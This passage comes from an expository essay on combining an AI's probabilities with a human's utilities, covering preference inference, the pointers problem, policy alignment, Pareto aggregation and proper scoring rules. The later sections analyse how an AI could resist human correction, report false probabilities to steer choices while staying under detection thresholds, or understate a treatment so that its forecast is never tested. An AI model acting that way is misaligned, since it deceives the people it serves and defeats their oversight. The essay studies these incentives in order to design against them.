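Any complete explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which of the household's acts are mistakes. Interviewing the household doesn't solve the problem, since its answers are also behaviour, and an observer who takes them as honest has already assumed something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer can't learn from observation alone what people want or how they go wrong, and must make assumptions about one or the other.

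People nevertheless infer one another's beliefs and desires all the time. To study how they might do this, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, showed participants animations of a student choosing lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There were two parking spots for the three trucks, and a building hid one spot from where the student started. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck until he can see the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A natural conclusion is that he wanted Mexican food and thought that truck might be round the corner.

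The model calculates how likely the student would be to take his route under many combinations of desires and initial beliefs, then applies Bayes' theorem to estimate what he wanted and believed. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with participants' ratings of what the student wanted and 0.76 with their ratings of what he had believed. It did substantially better than a version that inferred desires without accounting for his beliefs, and better than one that left out what he saw along the way.

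The inference depends mostly on the assumption that the student learns what is in plain view and acts sensibly on it. At the corner, what he can see changes but his tastes stay the same, so if he turns back there, an observer learns something about both his beliefs and his tastes. But the detour alone shows only that the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much more he would enjoy it, was worth the walk. He might have thought the truck was unlikely to be there but wanted it very much, or thought it was likely to be there and only mildly preferred it. The model weighs these possibilities using prior probabilities that its designers supply. It also assumes that a meal from a given truck is worth the same to him wherever the truck is parked. An assumption of this kind fails when, for example, money is worth more to someone in a flood.

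The correlations measure agreement with the participants, and the student was a cartoon with no real beliefs to check. An AI could use the same approach with a real household if it knew what the household had seen, such as the street's flood record. If it didn't know about the neighbour's wall, it might mistake a well-founded fear of flooding for an unusually strong desire to be insured.

### Acting only when every explanation agrees

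An AI that can't tell which explanation is right could keep all of them. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops the usual requirement that a person can rank every pair of acts. He represents the person's preferences with a set of functions that each give every act an expected utility. She prefers one act to another only if all the functions agree. A finite list of known preferences limits the set by linear inequalities, so a computer can check whether the functions agree.

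Each of Nau's functions gives the value of an outcome in a state with the probability already multiplied in, like the household's 35 for a flood and 15 for a dry year. That is enough to predict what the household would do alone, but the pairs of probabilities and utilities behind those figures disagree once the composite uses the AI's probability instead. If the household believed q and the AI forecasts p, the composite should buy when

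$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{7(1-q)}{3q} > 1$$

With a forecast of 0.2, buying the policy is right only if q, the probability the household had believed, is below about 0.37, so the composite can't decide. Changing the forecast only moves this threshold, to about 0.95 for a forecast of 0.9 and about 0.02 for a forecast of 0.01. As long as q could be anything between 0 and 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can settle whether to buy.

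Even a rough measure of the household's belief, q, can settle whether to buy. If a proxy shows that q is between 0.1 and 0.3, every remaining explanation favours buying. Tsakas's coin tosses may not be enough, because the household's scored forecast will be 0.5 whether it believes 0.5 or 0.2. Choosing the hedging option would show that q is below 0.5, but not whether it is below 0.37.

The set also can't include every explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann allow. If it includes the explanation that the household always fails to get what it wants, then for each utility function it also includes the reverse. The two rank acts in opposite orders, so the AI would never find an act that is better under every utility function in the set.

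In the insurance example, doing nothing while the explanations disagree has the same effect as declining insurance, because the household stays uninsured. The AI could instead tell the household members that it puts the chance of a flood at 0.2 and let them choose. They could then weigh the forecast against what they know about the wall, and nobody would have to work out their utilities.

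## Where the AI's beliefs and the human's values fail to fit

Letting the household choose avoids these difficulties by abandoning the composite. Even with correct measurements of the household's utilities and an AI that reports exactly what it believes, the composite can do something the household would strongly oppose. The things the household cares about may not appear in the AI's model of the world, or the household may have good reason to reject the AI's view of a plan. And if the AI or its owner has wishes too, the composite may refuse a deal that both sides want.

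### Values about things that nobody observes directly

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) begins with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one of them, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He would much prefer a world without it, but he probably won't notice it in the pictures and so will rank the two worlds similarly.

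According to Wentworth, a person's utilities depend mostly on latent variables, which are features of the world that the person infers rather than observes. The household sees a stain on the cellar wall, but it cares about whether the house is sound. The AI has its own model of the house, probably a better one, with different latent variables. Before the composite can use the household's utilities, someone has to solve the pointers problem, which here means finding whatever in the AI's model corresponds to "the house is sound".

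A person's latent variables may not match anything in the AI's model or even in the physical world. The household may also never have worked out whether its house is sound, since people usually think about such things only when they need to. Everything the household ever observes may be compatible with more than one answer.

In a 2021 follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, Demski separates several related problems that readers had confused with one another. He notes that the discussion assumes an approach in which an AI learns a person's values or has them loaded into it. The composite rule takes this approach, because it needs a human utility for every outcome in the AI's model.

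The flood example shows what can happen when the two vocabularies differ. Suppose the AI's states are three river levels at an upstream gauge. The household accepts the AI's probabilities for the river, but the two disagree about what the river will do to the house, because only the household knows about the neighbour's wall:

| River level | Probability of this level | Chance of a flood at the house, according to the AI | Chance of a flood at the house, according to the household |
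|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

As before, the AI puts the overall chance of a flood at 0.2 and the household puts it at 0.5. To use the household's utilities, the composite needs the value of insurance at each river level, which is 100c − 30, where c is the chance of a flood at that level. With the AI's chances, insurance is worth −30, +3.3 and +70 at the three levels, which averages −10, so the composite declines it. But if someone asks the household what insurance is worth when the river is at the middle level, it will say +70, because it expects a flood at that level. Its answers for the three levels are −13.3, +70 and +70, which average +20, so the composite buys insurance if it uses them.

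All of these answers are sincere, and the composite uses the AI's probabilities for the AI's own states throughout. The household's belief about the wall still determines the outcome, because the household used it to work out the utilities. That may help here, since the household is right about the wall. If there were no wall, the household's mistake would have affected the composite's decision without anyone noticing.

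### When the AI replaces its model

In 2011, Peter de Blanc described a version of this problem within a single artificial agent. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. If the agent's goal refers to those states and the agent adopts a better model with different ones, the goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and argued that the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

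He suggested treating both models as finite sets of states, with rules for how one state leads to another, and looking for the translation that makes them behave as similarly as possible. The translation can be probabilistic. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. If an AI once distinguished only "flood" from "no flood" and now uses river levels, it might translate the middle level as "flood" with probability 1/3 and "no flood" with probability 2/3. Insurance at that level would be worth 1/3 × 70 − 2/3 × 30 = +3.3, as in the calculation from the AI's chances.

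Matching states by their behaviour gives the agent a definite procedure, but two states can behave alike and still differ greatly in value. Suppose the old model has a nursery and a storeroom that flood and dry out in exactly the same way. The procedure can't show which room in the new model is the nursery. A composite can face the same problem whenever its AI adopts a new model. The household's utilities may then stop applying, even though the household has not changed its mind.

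### Preferences that are partly beliefs

A person may also want something mainly because she thinks it leads to something else. In the mid-nineteenth century, many Londoners thought that foul air caused cholera. Suppose one of them supplies the utilities for a composite whose AI knows that cholera spreads through water. She gives +50 to getting rid of the stench from the cesspits, mainly because she thinks this will prevent cholera, and −10 to dirtying the river. Emptying the cesspits into the river would do both, so the composite values the plan at +40 and carries it out.

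The AI can predict that the plan will make people ill, but its prediction has no effect because the human's table of utilities has no entry for illness. She had already included illness in her value for the stench, which would otherwise have been only +5. With a separate entry for illness, the plan would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 even before the composite counted the people who would catch cholera. Hanson's use of GDP as a measure of welfare mixes a belief into the values in the same way.

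The natural remedy is to ask people only what they want for its own sake and leave the means to the AI, but this makes the pointers problem harder. The AI can easily identify a stench or a river level, but people's opinions about them often depend on what they think will result. Health or a good home is closer to what people ultimately want, but it is much less clear which variables in the AI's model correspond to "a good home".

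Perhaps the AI should learn the person's concepts, improve them in ways she would endorse on reflection, and use the improved ones. Demski accepts this answer but thinks many people would rather the AI use its own, better concepts. The answer also gives the person's beliefs a role they don't have under the composite rule, because they partly determine which improvements she would endorse.

### What the human would want the AI to do

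Demski had already argued in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that an AI should not discard a person's beliefs. He supposes that a robot is helping a perfectly rational human with probabilities P_H and utilities U_H. If the robot's evidence is e, and R(e) = a means that it takes act a when it has that evidence, the human would like it to choose:

$$R(e) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P_H(s \mid R(e)=a) \, U_H(s)$$

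Here s is a complete description of the world, including the results of the act, so utility is assigned directly to s. Demski uses the term "policy alignment" for any attempt to approximate this formula. Since the formula depends only on the human's preferences, Jeffrey-Bolker rotation does not affect it, and the robot never has to separate the human's beliefs from her values. The composite would use the robot's probabilities in place of P_H.

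The formula does not tell the robot to copy what the human would have done alone. It asks what she would want done given the robot's evidence, and her answer depends on how good she thinks that evidence is. Suppose again that the household thinks the AI is equally likely to report 0.2 or 0.8. What the household expects to gain depends on its opinion of those reports:

| The household's opinion of the reports | Deciding alone | Composite | Policy alignment |
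|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +20 | +25 | +25 |
| Unrelated to floods | +20 | +10 | +20 |
| The wrong way round | +20 | −5 | +25 |

In the last row, the household puts the probability of a flood at 0.8 when the AI reports 0.2, and at 0.2 when the AI reports 0.8. It would therefore want the AI to buy insurance after a report of 0.2 and decline it after a report of 0.8. Policy alignment never has the lowest figure in any row, because it picks the act the household considers better for each report.

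These figures are the household's expectations, which may be wrong. If the reports are correct but the household thinks they are reversed, the policy-aligned AI will buy insurance only when the chance of a flood is 0.2. That policy actually earns −5 on average, while the composite would have earned +25. Using the human's beliefs instead of the AI's protects her from a bad forecaster, but she loses the benefit of a good one if she wrongly distrusts it.

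Demski responds to the objection that human beliefs are too poor to rely on by arguing that a policy-aligned AI would mostly act as if the human had learned from a great deal of information. For example, it could use the output of a machine learning algorithm if she trusts that algorithm more than herself. He concedes that people's beliefs are probably not coherent. The AI would therefore have to decide which of her beliefs to treat as errors, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to decide which of a person's acts are mistakes.

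The AI would also have to learn more than the human's choices so far. Benavoli and colleagues, whose robot learns values for whole acts, give the example of a worker at an online retailer. When a customer reports a faulty product, the worker can refund the money at once, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. A robot can learn to copy his choices without learning how often he thinks customers lie. But if the robot gets a new fraud detector, it needs to learn what he would want done given the detector's results, and he may never have thought about that. Demski worries about a similar problem, since the AI's evidence may be a huge stream of data that no human could understand.

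### A plan that the human thinks will be a disaster

In Demski's most direct argument against the composite, an AI thinks its plan will very probably have many good consequences, and the human thinks it will very probably have many bad ones. The AI must decide before they can test who is right. An AI that maximises the human's utilities using its own probabilities will carry out the plan. A policy-aligned AI will not, because the human does not want it to. Demski thinks the policy-aligned AI does the right thing.

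Suppose the AI can open a sluice gate before a storm. If the plan works, it saves the street, which the household values at +100, and if it fails, it floods the street, which the household values at −100. The AI thinks the plan has a 0.9 chance of working, so the composite values it at +80 and opens the gate. The household gives it a 0.1 chance even after taking account of the AI's opinion, and so expects −80. The composite and the household agree completely about how good or bad each outcome would be.

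Demski admits that one might doubt things would ever get this far. People want to be involved in big decisions about their future, so an AI that knew their values should have set up safeguards earlier. But this argument works only if the person's utilities cover how decisions get made as well as how things turn out. If all a household cares about is whether the street floods, for example, the AI has no reason to consult the household.

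Whether the AI should open the gate seems to depend on why the household still disagrees. If the AI has predicted dozens of similar storms correctly and the household doesn't know this, refusing may be a serious mistake. If the AI has never dealt with such a storm, the household may be right to treat its probability of 0.9 as a sign that something has gone wrong with the model. The composite opens the gate in both cases, and the policy-aligned AI leaves it shut in both. Neither rule takes the AI's record into account unless the record affects the probabilities that rule uses.

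The disagreement matters more when the human wants to correct the AI. An AI that is confident in its plan can resist people whose opposition it regards as irrational. A policy-aligned AI could be just as confident and still give way, because it might conclude that people would rather be able to correct it. Demski says the formula does not guarantee this conclusion, and suggests building in a strong bias towards it.

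He also gives a case in which the AI knows more than the human and makes no mistake. Suppose a very reliable predictor looks up the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor pays 1,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid 10 had the digit been odd. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for 10. A human who doesn't know the digit expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = 495 by being the kind of agent that pays, so she wants her AI to pay if asked. An AI that has always known that the digit is odd expects only to lose 10 by paying, so it refuses.

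This is a version of a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, and many people think that refusing is correct. Demski accepts that his example will not persuade them. The example relies on updateless decision theory, the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything, and he says he does not entirely accept that theory himself.

### The lottery numbers and other replies

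In *Alignment Newsletter #13*, Shah (2018) disagreed with Demski but acknowledged that he had probably misunderstood him. Shah thought Demski's post seemed to recommend imitating people over learning what they want. These approaches lead to different actions when the AI and the human know different things.

His example in the comments on *Policy Alignment* is an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers. He argues that it should buy the ticket even though its owner, who doesn't know the numbers, would oppose the purchase. Ideally it would explain itself first, but that might not be possible. Demski replies that if she thinks the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets are well calibrated, she will like the policy of buying in such cases, and a policy-aligned AI will buy. If she thinks they are badly calibrated, she has no reason to want the ticket.

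The human needs very little trust in the AI to want it to buy a lottery ticket. If the ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000,000, she should want the AI to buy it whenever she thinks the AI has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. The objection is stronger when acting on the AI's knowledge is expensive. Suppose a house is worth 300, the AI knows that a flood will make it worthless next month, and the owner can sell it today for 150. She will want to sell only if she thinks the AI is more likely than not to be right. If she thinks the chance is 40 percent, she will keep the house under policy alignment and lose its full value, while the composite would have sold it.

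Demski adds that an AI that had the right beliefs by magic would give people no reason to trust it. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Shah answers that he would still be happy with an AI that had the right beliefs and the right utilities, whether or not it could justify them. But he doesn't think anyone can build one, and for practical reasons he generally favours approaches like Demski's. By the end of the exchange, they mainly disagree about what counts as success in an ideal case.

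Shah also asks how a policy-aligned AI could do better than a human if it can't rely on its own more accurate probabilities. It might explain a plan to the human until she approved of it, but that would change her probabilities and utilities, so the AI would be aligned, in his words, "to a thing that I can manipulate".

The formula offers some protection against this because it uses the human's current probabilities and utilities. An AI that frightened the household into buying insurance could not use the household's later approval to justify it. But another commenter points out that the same feature could stop the AI from being useful. Suppose the AI has searched a million flood plans and found the best one. The household currently gives that plan about one chance in a million of being the best, so recommending it looks like a poor act. If the act is instead described as "recommend whatever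 the search found", it looks much better, provided the household trusts the search. Demski thinks the AI could give such advice, and said he would try to write up a proof.

He has a more general answer to the complaint that the AI could do only what people would think of on their own. If the human trusts some algorithm's beliefs more than her own, the AI can maximise her utilities using that algorithm's probabilities, since she would prefer that. The algorithm could be the AI's own forecasting system. Policy alignment would then give the same results as the composite, but only for decisions on which she trusts the AI enough.

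Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thinks the choice between the AI's beliefs and the human's depends mainly on what probabilities are. If they are objective, measuring something like how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they are subjective, measuring how much he cares about each possible world, he might want the AI to learn and use his. On the subjective view, a composite that replaced his probabilities would also replace some of his values, which it was supposed to leave unchanged.

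For floods, the choice seems easier than Dai's question suggests. The household's figure of 0.5 doesn't come from caring a great deal about worlds in which its cellar floods, and the household would want to use a lower figure if it learned that the wall did not exist. Dai's question is harder to avoid when applied to the assumptions that people and AIs start from before they have any evidence. He is unsure what his own should be and would happily change them if someone solved the philosophical problems, so he doubts that an AI should adopt them uncritically. Demski replies that such an AI would expect Dai's beliefs to change in response to good arguments, and might spend a lot of effort looking for those arguments.

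Another commenter says that if he had to build something immediately, it would maximise human utilities using the AI's beliefs, but ask for clarification when the result differed too much from what policy alignment would do. In the insurance example, both rules lead to buying at a forecast of 0.35, so the AI would go ahead. At a forecast of 0.2, the composite would decline insurance that the household values at +20, so the AI would ask, and the household could tell it about the wall.

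This compromise gets most of the benefit of a good forecaster on ordinary decisions and saves the human's attention for the rest. But to know when to ask, the AI has to estimate the human's beliefs as well as her utilities, and someone has to decide how large a difference is too large. The compromise also doesn't help with the sluice gate, because Demski's case allows no time to ask. A designer could make inaction the default, as policy alignment would here, but inaction may also flood the street when a storm is coming.

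### A bet that the composite refuses

Suppose now that the AI has wishes of its own, or acts for a company that does. There are two states, s1 and s2. The human gives s1 a probability of 0.1 and the AI gives it 0.9. They consider a bet in which the AI pays the human one unit of money in s2 and the human pays the AI one unit in s1. Each values a unit of money at one unit of utility.

| | Probability of s1 | Whose payoff | Expected value of the bet |
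|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 | Human's | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8 |
| AI | 0.9 | AI's | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8 |
| Composite | 0.9 | Human's | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 |

Both parties want the bet, but the composite refuses it. This violates the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does.

Averaging the two sets of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The average probability of s1 is 0.5, at which the bet is worth 0 to each side, so the group sees no reason to accept something that both of its members want. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the difficulty is general. They considered procedures that give a group its own probabilities and utilities and then maximise expected utility, and they imposed these conditions:

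- The procedure works for every combination of probabilities and utilities that the members might have.
- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group has them too.
- If every member expects more utility from one act than from another, the group does not choose the worse one.

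The theorem is that any such procedure has a dictator for beliefs, one member whose probabilities the group always adopts, whatever the others believe.

The composite already has a dictator for beliefs, the AI, and it satisfies the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because it takes its utilities from someone else. Giving the AI's utilities some weight would not be enough. Suppose a group uses the AI's probabilities and weights the two parties' utilities equally, and that the bet is worth 1 unit of utility to the human but only 0.1 to the AI. The human still expects +0.8 and the AI now expects +0.08, but the group values the bet at 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.08 = −0.36. However little weight the group gives the human's utilities, it will still refuse the bet if the AI's stake is small enough. To avoid refusing such bets, the group must take its utilities entirely from the AI as well,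 which means the AI decides for both of them.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin replied that a group has no reason to respect this agreement, which he called spurious unanimity. The human favors the bet because he considers s2 likely, and the AI favors it because it considers s1 likely. They disagree about both the facts and who should get the money, and only the combination of these disagreements leads both to favor the bet. The Pareto principle is persuasive when people want the same thing for compatible reasons. Here, at least one of them would probably reject the bet after learning the other's information.

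The bet also creates no overall gain. If the probability of s1 is p, the human's expected gain is 1 − 2p and the AI's is 2p − 1, which always add up to zero. In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler used this observation to propose a test. A trade counts as an improvement only if everyone wants it and there is a single probability function under which all those involved would expect to gain. This bet fails the test because no value of p gives both sides an expected gain.

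Whether an insurance policy passes the same test depends on how much the household values money in a flood. Suppose the insurer accepts the AI's forecast of 0.2 and expects a profit of 10 on the policy, while the household expects a gain of 20. If money is worth the same to the household with or without a flood, the household gains only if the chance of a flood is above 0.3, and the insurer gains only if it is below 0.3. No probability lets both gain, so they are betting against each other and the composite declines the policy. If money is worth four times as much to the household in a flood, the household gains whenever the chance is above about 0.1. Both sides then gain at any probability between about 0.1 and 0.3, including the forecast of 0.2, so the composite buys the policy.

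The composite also satisfies a weaker version of the Pareto principle. In 2004 Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet proposed that a group must follow a unanimous preference only when the outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The composite evaluates such choices exactly as the human does, so it can't reject anything he wants. They proved that under this principle and some technical conditions, the group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utilities are a weighted average of their utilities. The composite is the extreme case in which the AI's probabilities and the human's utilities get all the weight.

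Mongin's reply shows that the composite need not accept the bet merely because both parties want it, but it does not show that −0.8 is the right value for the human. If the human is right about s1, the composite has turned down a bet worth +0.8 to him. The AI also has a reason to misreport its beliefs, because it wants the bet and the composite would accept if the AI reported any probability below 0.5 for s1.

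## Steering the decision with false probabilities

An AI that is willing to lie about probabilities has a good deal of control over which act the composite chooses, not just over whether it accepts one bet.

### Which acts a false report can reach

If an act is best in some state, the AI can get the composite to choose it by reporting that this state is certain. The AI can also get the composite to choose some acts that are not best in any state. Suppose an insurer also offers the household partial cover, worth +40 in a flood and −10 in a dry year. Full cover, at +70 and −30, is better in a flood, and no cover is better in a dry year. But if the AI reports a flood probability between 0.2 and 0.4, partial cover has the highest expected utility of the three.

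If partial cover is worth only +30 in a flood and −20 in a dry year, the AI can't get it chosen, whatever probability of a flood it reports. Tossing a coin between full cover and no cover is worth +35 on average in a flood and −15 in a dry year, which is better in both cases. The coin toss therefore has a higher expected utility than partial cover whatever the probability of a flood, and so does at least one of full cover and no cover.

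Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that each act is optimal in some region of the possible beliefs, and that this region may be empty. A standard theorem of game theory identifies the empty ones: the region for an act is empty exactly when some mixture of the other acts is better in every state. The coin toss shows one direction. For the other, imagine a game in which the AI picks probabilities P to make act a look good, while an opponent picks a mixture m of the other acts to beat it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem:

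$$\max_m \min_s \, [U(m,s) - U(a,s)] = \min_P \max_b \, [EU_P(b) - EU_P(a)]$$

If no mixture beats a in every state, the left-hand side is at most 0, so some P makes a at least as good as every other act b. The AI can report that P.

The human's utilities therefore protect her only from acts that a mixture of the other acts would beat in every state, so the AI can still get her to accept a risky one. It can have the sluice gate opened by reporting any chance of success above 0.5, even if it knows that the plan will flood the street.

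### Lies too small to notice

An AI has less power to steer the decision if somebody checks its reports. Suppose the checker detects only errors larger than e. The household's threshold for choosing full cover over no cover is 0.3, so the AI can change the decision only if the right probability is within e of 0.3. As with an honest mistake, the wrong act then costs the household at most 100e. If e is 0.05, the AI can get a household whose right probability is 0.27 to buy a policy it doesn't need, at a cost of 3, but it can't do this to a household whose right probability is 0.2.

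An honest forecaster with errors of this size would also cause some of these losses, but it would sometimes err in the household's favour, whereas a dishonest one can err in the same direction in every doubtful case. If many households' correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI with e = 0.05 can sell an unnecessary policy to one household in twenty. Each of these buyers loses 2.5 on average, while the AI collects its full commission on each sale.

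Making e small requires a long record of forecasts. If the AI reports 0.3 for houses that really have a 0.25 chance of flooding, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 300 forecasts. A gap of 0.01 takes about 7,500. Even if the forecasts matched the flood rates exactly, the AI could still steer the decision by choosing how much detail to reveal.

### When only the chosen act is tested

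Insuring a household doesn't affect whether a flood comes, so every flood forecast gets tested. When the act does affect the outcome, the AI has to forecast the outcome of each possible act, and only the forecast for the chosen act gets tested. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that simply applying a standard proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports in this case.

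Suppose a patient can have treatment A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or treatment B, which succeeds with probability 0.05. The composite chooses the treatment with the higher reported chance of success, and the AI's penalty is the squared error of its forecast for that treatment:

| Report for A | Report for B | Treatment chosen | AI's expected penalty | Patient's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
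| 0.6 | 0.05 | A | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.05 | B | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | B | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The AI does best by reporting that A never works and giving a correct forecast for B. The human then chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never tested. Overstating B's chance of success would also get B chosen, but the AI would be penalized for the exaggeration. If the AI reported that A never works for a thousand patients, about 50 would recover instead of 600, and anyone who checked its record would find that treatments with a forecast of 5 percent had succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

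This AI prefers treatment B only because B almost always fails, which makes the result easy to predict. For an event with probability q, an honest forecaster's expected squared error is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.5. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that every strictly proper scoring rule gives better expected scores for more extreme probabilities, so an expert who cares only about accuracy has a reason to steer people towards predictable acts.

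Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both the best act and an honest forecast for it if the decision-maker always chooses the act that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so an honest forecast of 0.05 for a treatment that nearly always fails earns the same expected score as an honest forecast of 0.95 for one that nearly always works. The rule therefore gives the expert no reason to prefer the better treatment.

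*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes an asymmetric rule, from Othman and Sandholm's work, that can do better. If the forecast for the chosen treatment is p, the expert receives 2p − p² when the treatment succeeds and −p² when it fails. If an honest expert believes the chosen treatment will succeed with probability q, the expected score is q². This is 0.36 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the expert no longer gains by understating A's chances. The expert can still misstate B's chances without penalty, as long as B remains unchosen. No scoring rule can prevent this when the choice is deterministic, because changing the forecast for an untried treatment doesn't change the score.

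Chen and Kash extend the asymmetric rule to choices by expected utility by including the decision-maker's utilities in the payment. A composite already needs those utilities, so the extension may require little extra information. But the AI now gains when people count an outcome as a success, which gives it a reason to influence what they count as one. Hudson raises this difficulty for a related scheme by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which the expert chooses the act and receives a share of the resulting utility. The scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it honestly.

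Futarchy has a similar problem, because it cancels the trades on policies that don't go ahead. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which this rewards lying. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher probability of making a profit in a prediction market. The market probabilities are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar market is void and she earns nothing. If she also falsely lowers wind's probability to zero, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

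### Choosing at random

One remedy is to give every act some chance of being chosen, so that no forecast is safe from testing. Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper scoring rule then always exists. A simple way to build one is to divide the ordinary score for the chosen act by the probability of choosing it. If D(a) is the probability of choosing a and S(a) is the expected ordinary score for the forecast about a, the expert expects:

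$$\sum_a D(a) \, \frac{S(a)}{D(a)} = \sum_a S(a)$$

D(a) cancels, so the expert's forecasts affect its score only through their accuracy.

Suppose the composite gives 99 patients in 100 the treatment that looks better and gives one patient the other. An honest AI's expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. If the AI instead reports a probability of 0 for A, its expected penalty is 0.6 + 0.0475 = 0.6475, even though most patients now receive B. Lying now raises the expected penalty because one patient in 100 still gets A, and if A succeeds the AI receives a penalty of 100.

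The arrangement lowers the average patient's chance of success by 0.0055, since one in 100 receives a treatment whose chance of success is 0.55 lower. Using the worse-looking treatment less often reduces this loss but makes the scores more erratic. If the composite tried that treatment once in a million cases, an AI that lied would almost always escape the penalty, and the occasional penalty would have to be as large as a million. Hudson notes that training an AI with such small probabilities would take enormous amounts of data. He also doubts that people could commit themselves to taking a terrible action at random, such as opening the sluice gate to find out whether the AI was right that it would flood the street.

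Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested reweighted scores on simulated learners. The decision-maker chooses between two urns and hopes to get a "red" one, in which two-thirds of the balls are red instead of one-third. Several agents see different evidence about the urns and revise a shared forecast in turn. The agents quickly learned to report accurately when the choice was random and the scores were reweighted. When the decision-maker always took the urn that the forecast rated more likely to be red, they learned to manipulate her, although her decisions often remained surprisingly good.

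Chen and colleagues also show that if an expert only recommends an act, payments can make the expert recommend the one with the highest expected value, without any random choice. But a household that receives only a recommendation has no probability to compare with what it knows about the neighbour's wall.

### Experts who care about the decision

The AI in the treatment example cares only about its score. Boutilier studies experts who also care what the decision-maker does. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. His forecast can be scored against the weather wherever she holds the ceremony, but he may overstate the chance of rain and accept a worse score so that she rents the hall.

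The same can happen with insurance. Suppose the AI's penalty is the Brier score, and it also gains k, in the same units, whenever the household buys. If it believes the chance of a flood is 0.2, reporting just above 0.3 to make the household buy adds about 0.01 to its expected penalty, so it will lie if k is more than 0.01. In general, the AI gains overall from getting a household to buy if the household's chance of a flood is above 0.3 − √k, which includes every household with any chance of a flood when k is 0.09.

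Multiplying the penalty by 100 would reduce the range over which the AI gains by lying from √k to √k/10, but not to zero. Boutilier's remedy, called a compensation rule, removes the incentive to lie by deducting the expert's gain from its payment. The household would pay the AI according to the Brier score and subtract k whenever it bought a policy. The AI would then receive the same total for a given forecast error whether or not the household bought. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal for an interested expert if and only if it equals a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision.

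The AI also has to be willing to take part. Without a forecast the household will buy, so the AI can collect k by staying silent. To make the AI prefer an honest forecast whatever it believes, the household has to add a fee of at least k + 0.25, because an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty can be as high as 0.25. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or close to the decision-maker's own. No compensation is necessary if the expert always prefers the act that the decision-maker would choose given an honest forecast.

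The household must also know what the AI stands to gain. If k is 0.01 and the household deducts only 0.0075, the remaining 0.0025 still offsets the penalty for a lie of up to 0.05, which can lose the household up to 5. Boutilier proves bounds of this kind for cases where the decision-maker knows an expert's interests to within a given margin. A contract may state a commission exactly, but no such document exists for aims that an AI has picked up in training. Boutilier suggests that observed behaviour could narrow down an expert's interests, but an observer would again have to separate the expert's values from its beliefs.

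The household could also keep its threshold secret. An AI that didn't know the threshold might exaggerate too little to sell the policy, or more than it needed to. Boutilier finds that secrecy weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Secrecy is also hard to arrange in a composite if the same AI supplies the probabilities and does the calculation.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

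Floods don't respond to forecasts, but house prices can. If many owners take advice from the same AI, a forecast that prices will fall may prompt enough of them to sell to bring prices down. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by supposing that an event with probability p has a new probability once the expert has announced a forecast r:

$$\alpha r + (1-\alpha)p$$

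Here α measures the forecast's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control). An honest forecast of p leaves the probability at p, so it stays accurate after it is announced. But Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, if α is above 0 and p is not 0, 1/2 or 1, the expert can do better with some other forecast.

Under the Brier score, if α is below 1/2, the best forecast is

$$r = p + \frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2-4\alpha}$$

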